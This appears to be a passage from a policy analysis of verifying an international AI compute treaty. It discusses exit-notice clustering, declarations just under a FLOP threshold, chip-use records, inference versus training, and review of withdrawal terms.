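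Notices can also cluster because of elections, a shared security threat or the end of a budget year. If states without planned runs are leaving at the same time, politics probably explains more of the clustering than the clause does.

Declarations just under the compute threshold may mean that states are misreporting runs or keeping them small. They may also reflect budgets, the size of available clusters, or methods that achieve the same result with less computation. If the parties move the threshold and the declarations move with it, the threshold is probably the cause.

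Chip records can only roughly separate small runs from misreported ones. A thousand H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days at full speed. Real training uses only part of that capacity, which would give about 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30 per cent and just over 10²⁴ at 40 per cent. The same chip records could therefore fit either an honest or a false declaration slightly below a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would need the training logs to tell which it was.

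A fall in declared activity is more suspicious if chip use holds steady, because the chips must still be doing something. Often they will be running existing models for customers (inference). Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts by establishing whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. If inference explains the change, the models should have gained users or be doing more work for them. A developer may also have replaced one large training run with many experiments below the threshold. If neither explanation fits, a challenge inspection is justified.

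Some delays also suggest that a state is timing its actions around the clause, such as runs that begin just after the 24-month window closes, or safety tests that a departing state keeps postponing until its exit date. Late chip deliveries and construction problems can produce the same pattern, so inspectors should ask when the equipment was ready. If a state's chips sat idle for months before the window closed, the state was probably waiting for it to close.

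At a review, the parties can shorten the survival period, widen the window or change the inspection rules. A review every two or three years is more useful than one held after the first departures, because a state that has already left keeps its old terms unless it agrees to new ones.
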